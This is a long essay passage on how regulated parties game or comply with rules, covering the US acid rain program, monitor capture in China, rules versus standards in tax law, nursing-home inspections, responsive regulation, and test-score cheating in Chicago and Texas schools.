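The American acid rain program is probably the best example of a rule that held for years against firms with a lot of money at stake. Congress created it in 1990 to cut sulfur dioxide emissions from coal-burning power plants. The law set a national cap on emissions and divided it into one-ton allowances, which plants could buy and sell. The program covered 110 mostly coal-burning plants from 1995 and most other power plants from 2000.

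Coal plants had to fit their smokestacks with instruments that continuously measure the concentration of sulfur dioxide and the flow of gas. Multiplying the two gives the tons emitted each hour. Plants send these figures to the EPA every quarter and must hold one allowance for every ton emitted over the year. A plant that falls short pays $2,000 for each ton it is short, adjusted for inflation since 1990, and gives up the same number of allowances from the following year.

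For most of the 1990s an allowance cost less than $200. In Becker's terms, a plant that emitted a ton without one would save that amount and face a nearly certain penalty of more than $2,000. The EPA could identify a violation by subtracting a plant's allowances from its emissions, without having to catch anyone in the act or persuade a court that a violation had occurred. In nearly every year, nearly every plant had enough allowances.

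The rule also gave plants few ways to game it. They could install scrubbers, buy coal with less sulfur or generate less electricity, all of which reduced emissions. A plant could lower an accurate reading of its sulfur dioxide only by emitting less, whereas a school can raise its test scores by teaching the answers.

The program succeeded even though the power companies own and operate these monitors. The instruments record automatically, and the companies must calibrate them daily and regularly test them against separate equipment. The sulfur content of the coal also provides a rough check. If a monitor fails for long, the company must fill the gap with a high figure based on past readings or, in the worst cases, with the highest value the stack could produce. Switching off a monitor on a day of high emissions would therefore usually cost the company money, whereas in Jersey City the missing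 days did not count against the county.

Continuous meters need these safeguards. Chinese factories also had continuous stack monitors, but had enough technical control over them to produce inaccurate, favorable readings. After the government added outside checks on data quality, reported concentrations rose and pollution later fell.

Where measurement worked, the regulated party could not falsify the numbers, choose which ones counted or decide when measurements were taken. Danish employees do not report their own salaries, and the Gujarat plants could no longer pick their auditor. American power companies operate their own meters but have little control over what the meters record. Regulators have applied part of the same idea to cars by testing them on the road.

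The acid rain program had some advantages that regulators cannot always arrange. Railway deregulation had made low-sulfur coal from Wyoming cheaper to ship, so emissions would have fallen somewhat without the program, and compliance cost less than Congress had expected. Tons of sulfur dioxide are still only a proxy for damage, because an allowance covers one ton wherever the plant is, while the damage depends on where the acid falls.

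Sulfur dioxide is also easier to measure than many other things regulators care about, because it leaves a power plant through a few large stacks. Fertilizer washes off thousands of fields at once, and a pupil's curiosity can't be measured directly. A regulator may find out how likely a bank was to fail only after it has failed. Income is easier to observe, but what counts as income is partly a legal question. The British employers who paid bonuses in fine wine had not broken the rule, so they did not need to hide anything, and a higher chance of detection would not have deterred them.

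### Building compliance into the rule

Cynthia Giles ran the EPA's enforcement office for all eight years of the Obama administration and came to think that people expected too much of enforcement. In *Next generation compliance*, Giles (2022) writes that the rate of serious noncompliance is 25% or more for most environmental rules, although officials often say that almost all companies comply. She counts only the violations that pose the greatest risks to health and the environment. Ho and Honigsberg, in *Constructing Environmental Compliance*, point out that when the EPA inspected companies at random, it found far more violations than people commonly assumed. Nearly half of the manufacturers of ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, were violating the Clean Air Act.

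A company that can ignore a rule has little reason to spend money getting around it, so some failures people blame on gaming may be ordinary violations that nobody looked for.

Giles argues that compliance should be "built into" the rules themselves, a phrase Coglianese (2023) quotes in *Step Aside Chester Bowles*. She thinks the usual response to widespread violations, calling for more inspectors and tougher penalties, is the wrong place to start. In Becker's model, the government takes the rule as given and chooses how hard to enforce it, whereas Giles wants the people who write the rule to ask how companies will behave if no inspector ever comes. In *With Compliance Built In*, Giles (2021) makes this case especially for climate rules, where she thinks the country cannot risk a collapse in compliance.

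Under the acid rain program, for example, a company's reported emissions go up when monitoring data are missing, and the EPA does not need to know why they are missing. Under a more conventional rule, an inspector would have to notice that a monitor was off, find out why and prove that the company had turned it off on purpose.

Some rules with built-in compliance have worked very well, but regulators did not assign them to industries at random. Such rules may be easiest to write for industries that were already easy to police, such as a few hundred power companies with tall smokestacks. Giles is probably right that better drafting would improve many rules, but the acid rain program is weak evidence that it would work as well for farms or small workshops.

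### Capturing or starving the checker

Even a well-designed rule depends on people whose interests may differ from the public's. In regulatory capture, those who are supposed to oversee an industry or a government come to serve it instead. China's air monitoring is a recent example. Automation had made data harder to falsify, but local bureaus still ran the stations and could interfere with the equipment. In 2016 the central government handed about 1,500 stations to six private companies that it had chosen and would pay itself, an approach similar to the one used in Gujarat.

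Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that local governments responded by giving more business to the company that monitored them. According to their slides on the paper, a company's chance of winning a local contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base rate of 12.5%. After such contracts, pollution readings on the ground fell while satellite measurements did not. The effect came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. By a rough estimate, the collusion canceled between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvements in the cities where it occurred. At the upper end, those cities would have been better off without the reform.

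The economist Lin Yang (2026), in a discussion of *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, is not convinced that all of this was collusion. Yang notes that most of the contracts were for running other local monitors, and a city might reasonably hire a company that already worked there. The satellite data also average over squares ten kilometers wide. If a city moved polluting activity a few kilometers away from a monitor, the air at the monitor would really improve while the satellite average stayed the same. Yang adds that the reform may have helped even if the collusion was real, because local officials who could once tamper with readings for free now had to pay for it with contracts.

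Some tampering continued. In a 2018 case in the city of Linfen, people blocked the monitors' air inlets, sprayed water on the sensors and pointed electric fans at the sampling ports, which reduced readings by 30% to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and employees of the monitoring company. A former director went to prison for two years, and the company lost its license. Penalties like these may make other companies hesitate to risk a large central contract for a small local one, if they think they will be caught.

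A government can also weaken enforcement without corrupting anyone, by underfunding it. Gujarat's pollution board oversaw about 20,000 plants and gave the audits it received little more than a formal review. Industry representatives asked the state's High Court to abolish the audits because the board was not following up on them, but the court refused. In the United States, the EPA tried in the 1990s to require more frequent monitoring of the finest particles, then granted exemptions after states complained about the cost. At the pace Zou observed, the monitors for those particles would not all run continuously until 2035.

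Becker's model helps to explain why governments let this happen. They have to pay for inspectors and courts every year, whereas a harsher penalty costs almost nothing to put into law. He thought this could create constant political pressure to spend little on enforcement and make up for it with harsher punishments for the few offenders who were caught. Gujarat was in roughly this position before the experiment, when its regulator had the power to shut down factories but very little reliable information about which ones to shut down.

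## The view that rules must be enforced by their purpose

In the 1980s, a British company could keep debts out of its accounts by putting them in an "orphan subsidiary". Company law required a parent company to report its subsidiaries' debts, and defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled the composition of the board. McBarnet describes an easy way around both tests. The parent and its bank each held half the shares and appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. This let the parent win every vote without the company legally being its subsidiary.

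As with the bonuses paid in fine wine, tougher enforcement would have done little, so in 1989 Parliament broadened the definition to cover companies that the parent had a stake in and actually dominated. A parent could not escape the definition just by rearranging votes, but someone now had to judge who really ran each company.

Supporters of this approach argue that the people who write rules cannot foresee every manoeuvre. Those who want to avoid a rule can read it before they act, then look for a gap, restructure a deal to fit an exemption, or stop just short of a threshold. McBarnet thinks that rigid definitions make this easier. If a court or regulator can decide afterwards whether the conduct defeated the rule's purpose, they can no longer avoid the rule just by complying with its wording.

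### Deciding before or after the fact

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between the two as mainly one of timing. Officials who write a bright-line rule, such as a 55 mph limit, settle what the law requires before anyone acts. Under an open standard, such as "drive safely", a court settles it afterwards. Either way, someone has to work out how fast is too fast. A government that sets a limit does this once. Without a limit, every driver has to predict what a court would think, and the courts have to work it out in each case that reaches them.

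Whether a precise rule is worth writing therefore depends heavily on how often people will use it. Suppose the rule costs $500,000 more to write than a standard, because officials have to study the problem first, but saves $1,000 in legal advice and court time with each use. The rule is cheaper if people use it more than 500 times. Drivers would use a speed limit that often in its first morning. A rule for a type of chemical spill that happens once in ten years would probably never be used that often, so the government would do better to require reasonable care and let a court work out the details if a spill occurs.

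People are also more likely to learn what the law requires, and to follow it, when finding out takes little time or money.

Kaplow separates the question of timing from that of complexity. A government could set one speed limit for all roads or hundreds of different ones, and a court could consider a few facts or many when deciding whether someone drove safely. The difference in timing can also shrink, because a court's decision under a standard sets a precedent that people can then treat as a rule.

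### Rare transactions that become common

Kaplow's calculation depends on an estimate of how often each situation will arise. The tax scholar David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that tax planners change those frequencies. A transaction may be rare because it has no business use, but if a precise rule happens to tax it too lightly, planners will sell it to their clients and it will soon be common. People drafting a rule therefore have to get even the rare transactions right, and the rule grows longer with each one. Drafters can leave these transactions out of a standard because a court can deal with any that turn up, and few will turn up if planners expect the court to do so.

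Suppose a country charges a 5% tax on the sale of a building. The only exception is for owners who exchange buildings, and they can use cash to make up any difference in value. Only a few families swap homes each year, so officials expect the exception to cost almost nothing.

Ann wants to sell an office building for $1 million, which would mean $50,000 in tax. Her buyer first buys a shed for $10,000, paying $500 in tax, and then exchanges the shed and $990,000 in cash for the office building. The second transaction is exempt because it is an exchange of buildings. Even if the lawyers charge $4,500, Ann and her buyer save $45,000 between them, and the shed can be used again in the next sale.

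Officials might respond by limiting the cash to 20% of the value of the larger building. A buyer who owned several smaller buildings could then give Ann one worth $800,000, plus $200,000 in cash, for her offices. She could exchange that building for one worth $640,000 and $160,000 in cash, and continue in the same way. After ten exchanges she would have about $893,000 in cash and a building worth $107,000, which she could sell for a tax of about $5,400. To stop this, officials would need a rule about series of exchanges and a definition of a series.

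An open standard could exempt exchanges unless their main purpose was to avoid tax. Its drafters would not have to think of sheds in advance, and a judge would quickly see that Ann had no use for one. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, accepts that complexity may be unavoidable where people scheme to get around simple commands, as they do in tax.

A standard is harder to enforce than to write, though. Tax officials would still have to find out about the shed and win in court. And if the judge relied on the shed being worth only 1% of the offices, the next planner would offer a building worth 10% and argue that the case was different.

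### Thirty-one standards or a thousand

In *Rules and Principles*, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (2002) argues that precise rules give more certainty than broad principles when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake, but less when it is complex and changing and large economic interests are involved. A dense body of rules offers well-advised firms more exceptions and contradictions to exploit, which makes it harder to predict how the law as a whole will apply. Supporters of precise rules can therefore claim certainty as an advantage only for the first kind of subject. For the second, Braithwaite would still write detailed rules, but as non-binding guidance under binding principles.

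Some of his evidence comes from *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995), which compared nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and state rules brought the total for most inspectors to over a thousand. The Braithwaites at first found the Australian standards embarrassing and did not believe inspectors could apply them consistently.

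To test this, an experienced nurse joined the official team of two or three inspectors at each of about 50 Australian homes. The nurse and the team did not discuss the standards during the visit. Each then rated the home on every standard as met, needing action, or needing urgent action. Their independent ratings for "homelike environment" matched in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they compared notes. The total score across all 31 standards had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

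American researchers had found much less agreement. In Tennessee, two teams inspected the same 21 homes a day apart, and the second team cited only 25% of the regulations the first had cited. In a Wisconsin project, state and federal teams found 437 deficiencies in 20 homes and agreed on 8% of them, but their visits were about a month apart. The highest American agreement rate was 58%, in 13 homes that both teams visited at the same time.

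Nobody ran the same test in both countries, and these figures probably exaggerate the difference. The American percentages cover only the rules that inspectors cited, while the Australian ones cover every rating. Suppose two teams check 500 rules, each cites 30, and 10 of their citations match. They agree on only 20% of the deficiencies that either team cited, but on 92% of the rules. The high Australian figures do not seem to come from easy passes, since for 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the homes passed, and inspectors agreed about failures as readily as about passes.

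Braithwaite and Braithwaite also drew on observations of 103 inspections, which suggest why more rules might produce less consistency. American inspectors could not check a thousand rules, so they looked for problems and then searched for a rule to cite. The long list gave them more discretion, because they could cite one rule or several, and a minor rule or one that would count as a repeat violation, depending on what they thought of the home. One team passed a home on every dietary rule because the problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of the same rules. Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss the evidence on each one, and they had to explain every rating to the home's managers.

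Managers also found precise requirements easier to game. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff could wheel in people who were asleep. *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), a later book from the same research, calls this "ritualism", which means going through the required motions while losing sight of their purpose.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite warn that their samples were small and their conclusion may be wrong. They also suspect that Australian inspectors agreed with each other partly because they did not investigate very thoroughly. American inspectors watched staff giving out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem that Australian inspectors consistently missed. Harkins cites many studies since the 1990s that found American inspection results unreliable, but these do not show that a shorter list would have fixed the problem. Australian nursing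 homes also rarely took the government to court in these years. The study is therefore better evidence that inspectors can apply broad standards consistently than that such standards would survive a determined legal challenge.

### The costs of judging by purpose

Lawyers often object to enforcing rules by their purpose because people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. The objection is especially strong in tax, because the state is taking people's property and ought to define what it will take. Many countries nevertheless have general anti-avoidance rules, which let the authorities cancel a tax advantage that defeats the law's purpose. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?* replies that some uncertainty is unavoidable, since even the most specific rules leave borderline cases. Muchmore (2016)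 goes further in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, arguing that legal uncertainty does less harm than people suppose and that appeals to certainty are often really about who gains.

Training can make a vague standard more predictable. In Australia, 93% of nursing directors had taken a course on the 31 standards. When 410 of them rated their own nursing homes, they agreed with the inspectors on 92% of ratings on average. They did this soon after the inspectors had visited, which may have increased the agreement.

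Uncertainty can still put people off legitimate activity. Under the tax on buildings, suppose two families want to swap homes worth $1 million each, and each family would be $10,000 better off. If they see a 25% chance that a court will call the swap a disguised sale and charge each of them $50,000, they will stay where they are. Ann and her buyer would go ahead at the same odds, because a 75% chance of saving $50,000 is worth more than the $5,000 in costs. Unless the law added a penalty to the tax, they would give up only if they thought their chance of losing was at least 90%. At a 25% risk, the standard would therefore stop the honest swap and allow the avoidance. The standard works well if the court can tell the two cases apart and the people in both know that it can.

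Different judges may also treat similar cases differently. When inspectors applying broad standards gave some American nursing homes worse ratings than similar homes, the homes complained, and their complaints were one reason the rules multiplied. But precise rules can be unfair too. Cauble (2021) points out in *Unsophisticated Taxpayers, Rules Versus Standards, and Form Versus Substance* that precise rules are simpler for taxpayers who study the law before acting but can be more confusing for those who do not. A family that sold its home and bought another, unaware that exchanges were exempt, would pay the tax that Ann avoided.

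Discretion also helps an official who wants to go easy on a friend or a large local employer. Officials cannot easily explain away a reading above a legal limit, but an inspector who calls a grim nursing home "homelike" can say it was a matter of judgment. Australian inspectors had to produce their notes for and against each rating when a home appealed against enforcement. This helped restrain harsh inspectors but did little to restrain lenient ones, since no home would appeal against a rating that was too high.

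Few governments rely on only one approach. Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, argues that complex regulatory systems cannot fairly be called either rules-based or principles-based. A research paper for the UK government likewise found that most real systems are hybrids, and that there is little systematic evidence comparing the two. A tax authority could, for example, publish a list of exchanges it will always accept and judge the rest by their purpose. The families could then swap homes without worrying, while Ann would risk having her exchange refused. Tax planners would study the list, so the authority would also need the power to refuse deals designed to match it.

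To use that power well, a judge needs to understand a transaction about as well as the people who designed it, who may have spent months on it with better-paid advisers. The designers also decide what to put in writing. Ann's lawyers could advise her to rent out the shed for a year and keep letters about her plans for it, so that a court would find a business reason for the exchange. She would then be optimizing against the judge's opinion instead of the text, and that opinion can also be a bad proxy for the rule's purpose.

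## The view that the organization's own aims matter more than the rule

On a fourth view, gaming depends less on the wording of a rule than on what the people subject to it want. A seller who thought the tax on buildings was fair would pay it, even if her lawyer had told her about the shed.

Supporters of this view point to firms that comply when they could safely refuse. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992) draws on Braithwaite's interviews and observations in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Profit-making nursing homes often agreed to expensive changes, even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Managers said they had agreed because it was the law, or because the inspector had convinced them that residents would benefit. The owners of two otherwise grim homes took a substantial loss to keep caring for residents who had run out of money.

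Many homes seemed to rank their aims. Some set a minimum standard of care and pursued profit only once they had met it, while many church and charitable homes first made sure they could stay in business and then provided the best care they could. A minimum could be very low. Restraints save staff time, and in 1986 homes in Nevada restrained 77% of their residents, though some homes refused to tie down any resident.

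Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. He thought the other 75% would probably comply, but only if the dishonest 5% faced a credible threat of punishment. These figures were his impression, but they suggest why a regulator might need both goodwill and penalties.

### Persuasion first

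A regulator usually cannot tell in advance which kind of firm it is dealing with. Ayres and Braithwaite propose responsive regulation, in which the regulator starts by assuming good faith and then responds to how the firm behaves. In their main example, the regulator first tries to persuade the firm to fix the problem. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes. If the firm still resists, the regulator suspends its license and finally revokes it. When the firm's conduct improves, the regulator goes back to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom, with persuasion.

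The approach borrows from game theory, where "tit for tat" means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. The political scientist John Scholz applied it to regulation. Suppose a factory's yearly costs under a rule are as follows.

| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator gets tough |
|---|---|---|
| Factory complies | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Factory evades | $10,000 | $50,000 |

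In any single year, evading is cheaper whatever the regulator does. But if the regulator plays tit for tat, a factory that evades for one year and then complies pays $10,000 in the first year and $60,000 in the second, which is $10,000 more than it would have paid by complying in both. So even a firm that cares only about money should comply if it expects to deal with the regulator for years, though it should cheat if it will meet the regulator only once.

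The regulator also has to detect the cheating. Suppose it detects one evasion in ten, and the factory evades until caught, complies for a year and then starts again. Its costs average about $14,500 a year, less than half the cost of honest compliance. With these numbers, cheating stops paying only if the regulator detects more than two-thirds of evasions, so simple tit for tat is too forgiving for a regulator with poor information. The pyramid reduces this problem because a firm that keeps resisting faces heavier penalties and more frequent inspections.

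Ayres and Braithwaite put persuasion first partly because it takes fewer resources than prosecution. Mine inspectors who prosecute at every opportunity will spend more time in court than in mines. Friendly inspectors also learn more. In nearly all the American and Australian nursing home inspections Braithwaite observed, at least one staff member gave the inspectors a useful tip.

Their most important reason is that punishment can change what people want, so a harsh regulator can create some of the gaming it is trying to prevent. They imagine an honest taxpayer, Smith, who has misunderstood a deduction. He will probably apologize and pay if the auditor treats this as a mistake, but if the auditor treats him as a cheat, he will stop trying to follow the law and start trying to beat the tax office. Firms that resent their treatment look for loopholes, and the regulator writes more rules to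 close them.

Persuasion alone would not work on firms that care only about profit. A single drastic penalty is not much better, because a regulator whose only penalty is to take a television station off the air will rarely dare to use it, and the stations know this. Steps between these extremes make the threat believable. Valerie Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007) adds that officials should escalate when they see no genuine effort to comply, and should explain their disapproval fully and respectfully.

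The evidence that this order works best is thin. Among 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and a colleague found a group that almost never used its enormous powers, but they could not tell from the data whether those agencies achieved more than the others. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who reversed the pyramid when they enforced new energy efficiency requirements. They started strict and became more flexible and cooperative only once they knew how firms behaved and whether the firms were willing to comply. That may be the safer order when a regulator knows little about the firms and a first offense could do great harm.

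### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested whether a penalty can make behavior worse. They studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centers closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind if parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. These centers dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17.

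| Late pick-ups per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centers with the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had felt they should not take advantage of a teacher's kindness, but the fine led them to see her time as something they could buy. On this explanation, they still saw it that way after the fine ended, except that her time was now free.

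Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation that does not involve conscience. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have worried that the center would do something serious, such as expelling their child. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the center dropped the fine. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. If the second is right, the parents were responding to expected penalties all along, much as Becker would predict.

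Other fines have worked as intended. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers in Israel and elsewhere ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. Those drivers already knew that running a red light carried a fine, so they probably learned nothing new from the increase about how seriously the authorities took the offense. In later survey experiments, people who read about a day-care center's fine for lateness also said they would be late less often.

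The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centers in 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, rather than by the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Before 2013 it had sent late parents a letter of reprimand, so its policy as a whole looked a lot like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The figures compare only two years, and the town changed several things at once. Still, the case suggests that a fine need not drive out a sense of duty if people understand the reason for it and know that harsher penalties can follow.

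### Fourteen pulp mills

Comparing firms under similar rules would test this view better than studying parents, who are not organizations. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the American states of Washington and Georgia. They interviewed managers and collected data on water pollution for 1998 and 1999. They chose the mills to include some with excellent reputations and some without, so the sample was not random.

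The mills generally did better than the law required. The nine North American mills with comparable permits discharged, on average, 38% of the organic waste their permits allowed. This does not prove that managers cared about rivers, because discharges vary, so a careful firm will leave a margin, and many managers expected the limits to tighten. But among the 12 mills with data, the three dirtiest discharged an average of 4,769 kilograms of organic waste a day, more than four times as much as the three cleanest, and the amount of pulp they produced did not explain the gap.

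Differences in legal pressure explained little of this variation. American regulators were stricter and quicker to punish, but American mills were no cleaner on average. Mills in the same state differed as much as mills in different countries. With so few mills, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Regulation mattered much more over the longer run. British Columbia's mills cut their organic waste per ton of pulp by 91% between 1990 and 1999, and Kagan and colleagues attribute the industry's largest reductions to expensive equipment that firms installed in response to regulation.

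Public pressure seemed to explain more. Two mills in Washington, which the researchers call TS and JF, had the same regulators, but TS discharged 1,271 kilograms of organic waste a day and JF about 4,726. The researchers partly estimated JF's figure because that mill also used a dirtier process. TS stood on the waterfront of a large city, and its environmental manager met local campaigners two or three times a month. JF was the main employer in a small, remote town. The researchers could not quantify public pressure, so this part of their explanation rests on case studies like these. Pressure did not always work. When Greenpeace campaigned against a mill in New Zealand, the managers went to court and ran their own publicity campaign, and the mill had the highest organic discharges in the sample.

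Before analyzing the pollution data, the researchers also rated how committed each mill's managers were to environmental goals. Mills run by "True Believers" discharged an average of 1,288 kilograms of organic waste a day. The average was 2,304 for "Environmental Strategists", 3,607 for "Committed Compliers" and 4,726 for the one clear "Reluctant Complier", JF. The correlation between the rating and organic waste was 0.76, so the rating could account for a little over half of the variation. The pattern was weaker for other pollutants, and the True Believers did worse than the Strategists on suspended solids.

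The rating covered practices such as staff training and internal audits as well as motive. Money may also have played a part, since mills whose parent companies had been more profitable in the early 1990s tended to have more ambitious managers at the end of the decade. The sample was too small to separate these influences statistically.

### When good intentions cost too much

Competition can make it expensive for a firm to act on its principles. One mill in British Columbia invested $1 billion in new facilities and began making pulp without any chlorine. The paper was cream-colored and cost more, and customers did not buy enough of it, so the mill went back to using some chlorine.

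Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham later studied diesel pollution from American trucking, where many small firms compete fiercely and the public rarely knows which company owns a truck. Their earlier findings about large, conspicuous pulp mills did not hold for these firms. In *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (2009), they found that public pressure on the trucking firms was minimal and that the firms' environmental performance followed from economic choices. They concluded that the industry was unlikely to improve much without strong direct regulation.

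In some markets, customers want a firm to break the rules. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. An honest garage could therefore lose business to a lenient one, and over time the market might favor lenient garages even if most owners would rather be honest.

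Stated values are also poor evidence of real ones. Some of the executives who told Braithwaite that they took ethics and the law seriously also admitted that lawbreaking was widespread in their company or industry. A nursing home inspector told him that she liked to remind managers that everyone's main concern was the residents. She knew this was often untrue, but no manager could openly say otherwise. The tactic can shame a manager into making improvements, but the manager's agreement is weak evidence of what will happen after the inspector leaves.

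If a regulator went easier on firms with an impressive ethics policy, every firm would soon adopt one. Kagan and colleagues knew that firms can adopt formal environmental plans for show, so they judged managers partly by how they had handled particular problems. But managers supplied many of the accounts of these problems and could have made themselves look better. Paying firms for good behavior might encourage more pretense. In *Rewards and Regulation* (2002), John Braithwaite argues that firms are more likely to try to game a regulator than a competitive market, and that punishment is therefore more useful in regulation than reward.

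### Different firms under the same rule

If an organization's aims matter more than the rule, two organizations with different aims should keep behaving differently for years under the same rule and monitoring. The other views give less reason to expect this. In Becker's model, two factories with the same costs and the same chance of being caught make the same choice. If every fixed rule eventually fails, the more scrupulous factory should in time copy its rival's tricks.

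Kagan and colleagues have some evidence on this from six American mills. Three had managers in the two most committed groups and three did not, and each set included one mill in Georgia and two in Washington. The researchers compared each mill's average and maximum discharges of two pollutants between 1990 and 1999, making 12 comparisons per set. The mills with committed managers improved in all 12, and the others in only three. But the researchers rated the managers at the end of the decade, when those at the improving mills had better results to describe, and the mills also differed in their neighbors and finances.

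A stronger test would follow a mill through a change of owner while the rule, the monitor and the neighbors stayed the same. TS comes closest to this. Its previous owner was notorious for neglecting the local environment, and the mill became open to campaigners only after a new company bought it in the early 1980s. But the city was changing and regulation was tightening in the same years, so the mill's later record can't be credited entirely to the new owners.

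## Whether a measure still does good once it is a target: schools and hospitals

Campbell's cases show that people corrupt a measure once it decides their future. But even a heavily gamed target could leave pupils better taught or patients treated sooner. Schools and hospitals are good places to test which effect is larger, because governments have judged thousands of them by the same few numbers. Researchers can often check those numbers against measures that did not affect ratings, such as a separate test or pupils' later earnings.

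### Changed answers in Chicago

From 1996, Chicago put an elementary school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school that did not improve could close, and its staff could lose their jobs. Pupils in three grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up. School staff handled the answer sheets after the test, officially to erase stray pencil marks and darken faint answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for signs that some staff had also changed pupils' answers.

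They had the answers that pupils in grades three to seven gave to every question between 1993 and 2000. One sign of cheating was a jump in a class's scores that did not last, since a pupil whose teacher corrected her answers has learned nothing that will help her next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class from 0 to 1 by its gain this year, ranked it again by the same pupils' gain the next year, and calculated

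(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks in the middle both times scores 0.5. A class that ranks at 0.95 and then at 0.10 scores about 1.7, close to the maximum of 2.

The other sign was in the answers. The quickest way to cheat is to change the answers to the same run of questions for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers that was least likely to have arisen by chance. It would be very odd for fifteen weak pupils all to get the last five questions right, since those are usually the hardest, but not for ten strong pupils all to get the first five right. They also looked for classes whose answers were too similar overall, or similar on only some questions, and for classes that missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

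A good teacher can produce a jump in scores, and a long unit on fractions can make pupils' answers alike, so neither sign alone is strong evidence of cheating. In most classes the two signs were only weakly related, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with a jump followed by a slump rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess as cheating and estimated that it happened in 4–5% of classes each year. The real figure is probably higher, because when they tested their method by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected the change less than 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher with similar gains only 2% of the time.

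In 2002 the school system let them retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that prevented cheating.

| Classes | Reading gain since 2001, original test | Reading gain since 2001, retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain only | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Random sample (reading and math combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

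The average reading gain across the city was 14.3 points, so the most suspicious classes lost all their apparent extra progress, while classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept theirs.

Cheating was also more common where teachers had more to gain from it or could do it more easily, as Becker would have expected. After 1996 it rose in classes with low earlier scores but not in the others. It was about 50% more common where teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and 65% less common in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to alter two different tests.

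The cheating probably had little effect on Chicago's average score. On the retest, the most suspicious classes lost about 14 points more than the random sample. If 5% of classes had cheated that heavily, they would have raised the city's average by less than one point. Jacob and Levitt think that ordinary exam security, like that for the SAT, would prevent most of this cheating at fairly low cost.

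### Pupils near the pass mark

Exam security would not stop teachers from concentrating on the pupils whose scores most affect the school's rating. The No Child Left Behind law, which took effect in 2002, made states rate schools by the share of pupils who passed a test. If the pass mark is 60, a school's rating rises when one pupil improves from 58 to 61 but not when another improves from 20 to 50, although the second pupil has learned far more.

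In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago after this law and after the city's own 1996 reform. Both times, reading and math scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The paper quotes a press report in which someone recalls an instruction to "cross off the kids who would never pass", along with those who would pass anyway, and to work with the rest.

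The target therefore seems to have helped some pupils without lowering the scores of the weakest, though the law was meant to help them too. The formula was more at fault than the test. Neal and Schanzenbach argue that the choice of pass mark determines how teachers divide their time among pupils of different abilities. A rating based on every pupil's progress would give schools less reason to ignore anyone, and many states later added measures of progress.

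### A second test that does not count

Higher scores do not always mean pupils know more. Among Texas pupils who began ninth grade in 1994, about 58% had passed the state's eighth-grade math exam. Six years later the figure was 91%. The state published the questions after each exam and hardly changed the content between 1994 and 1999, so teachers had a good idea of what to expect.

One way to check such a gain is to give pupils another test of similar material, in a different format, that does not affect their school's rating. If they have learned more math, they should do better on both. Daniel Koretz, a researcher on educational testing, and Sheila Barron used this approach in a 1998 study of Kentucky. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues report in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* that in this and similar studies, scores on the official test often rose dramatically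 while scores on the other test rose only slightly or not at all. Researchers call this score inflation.

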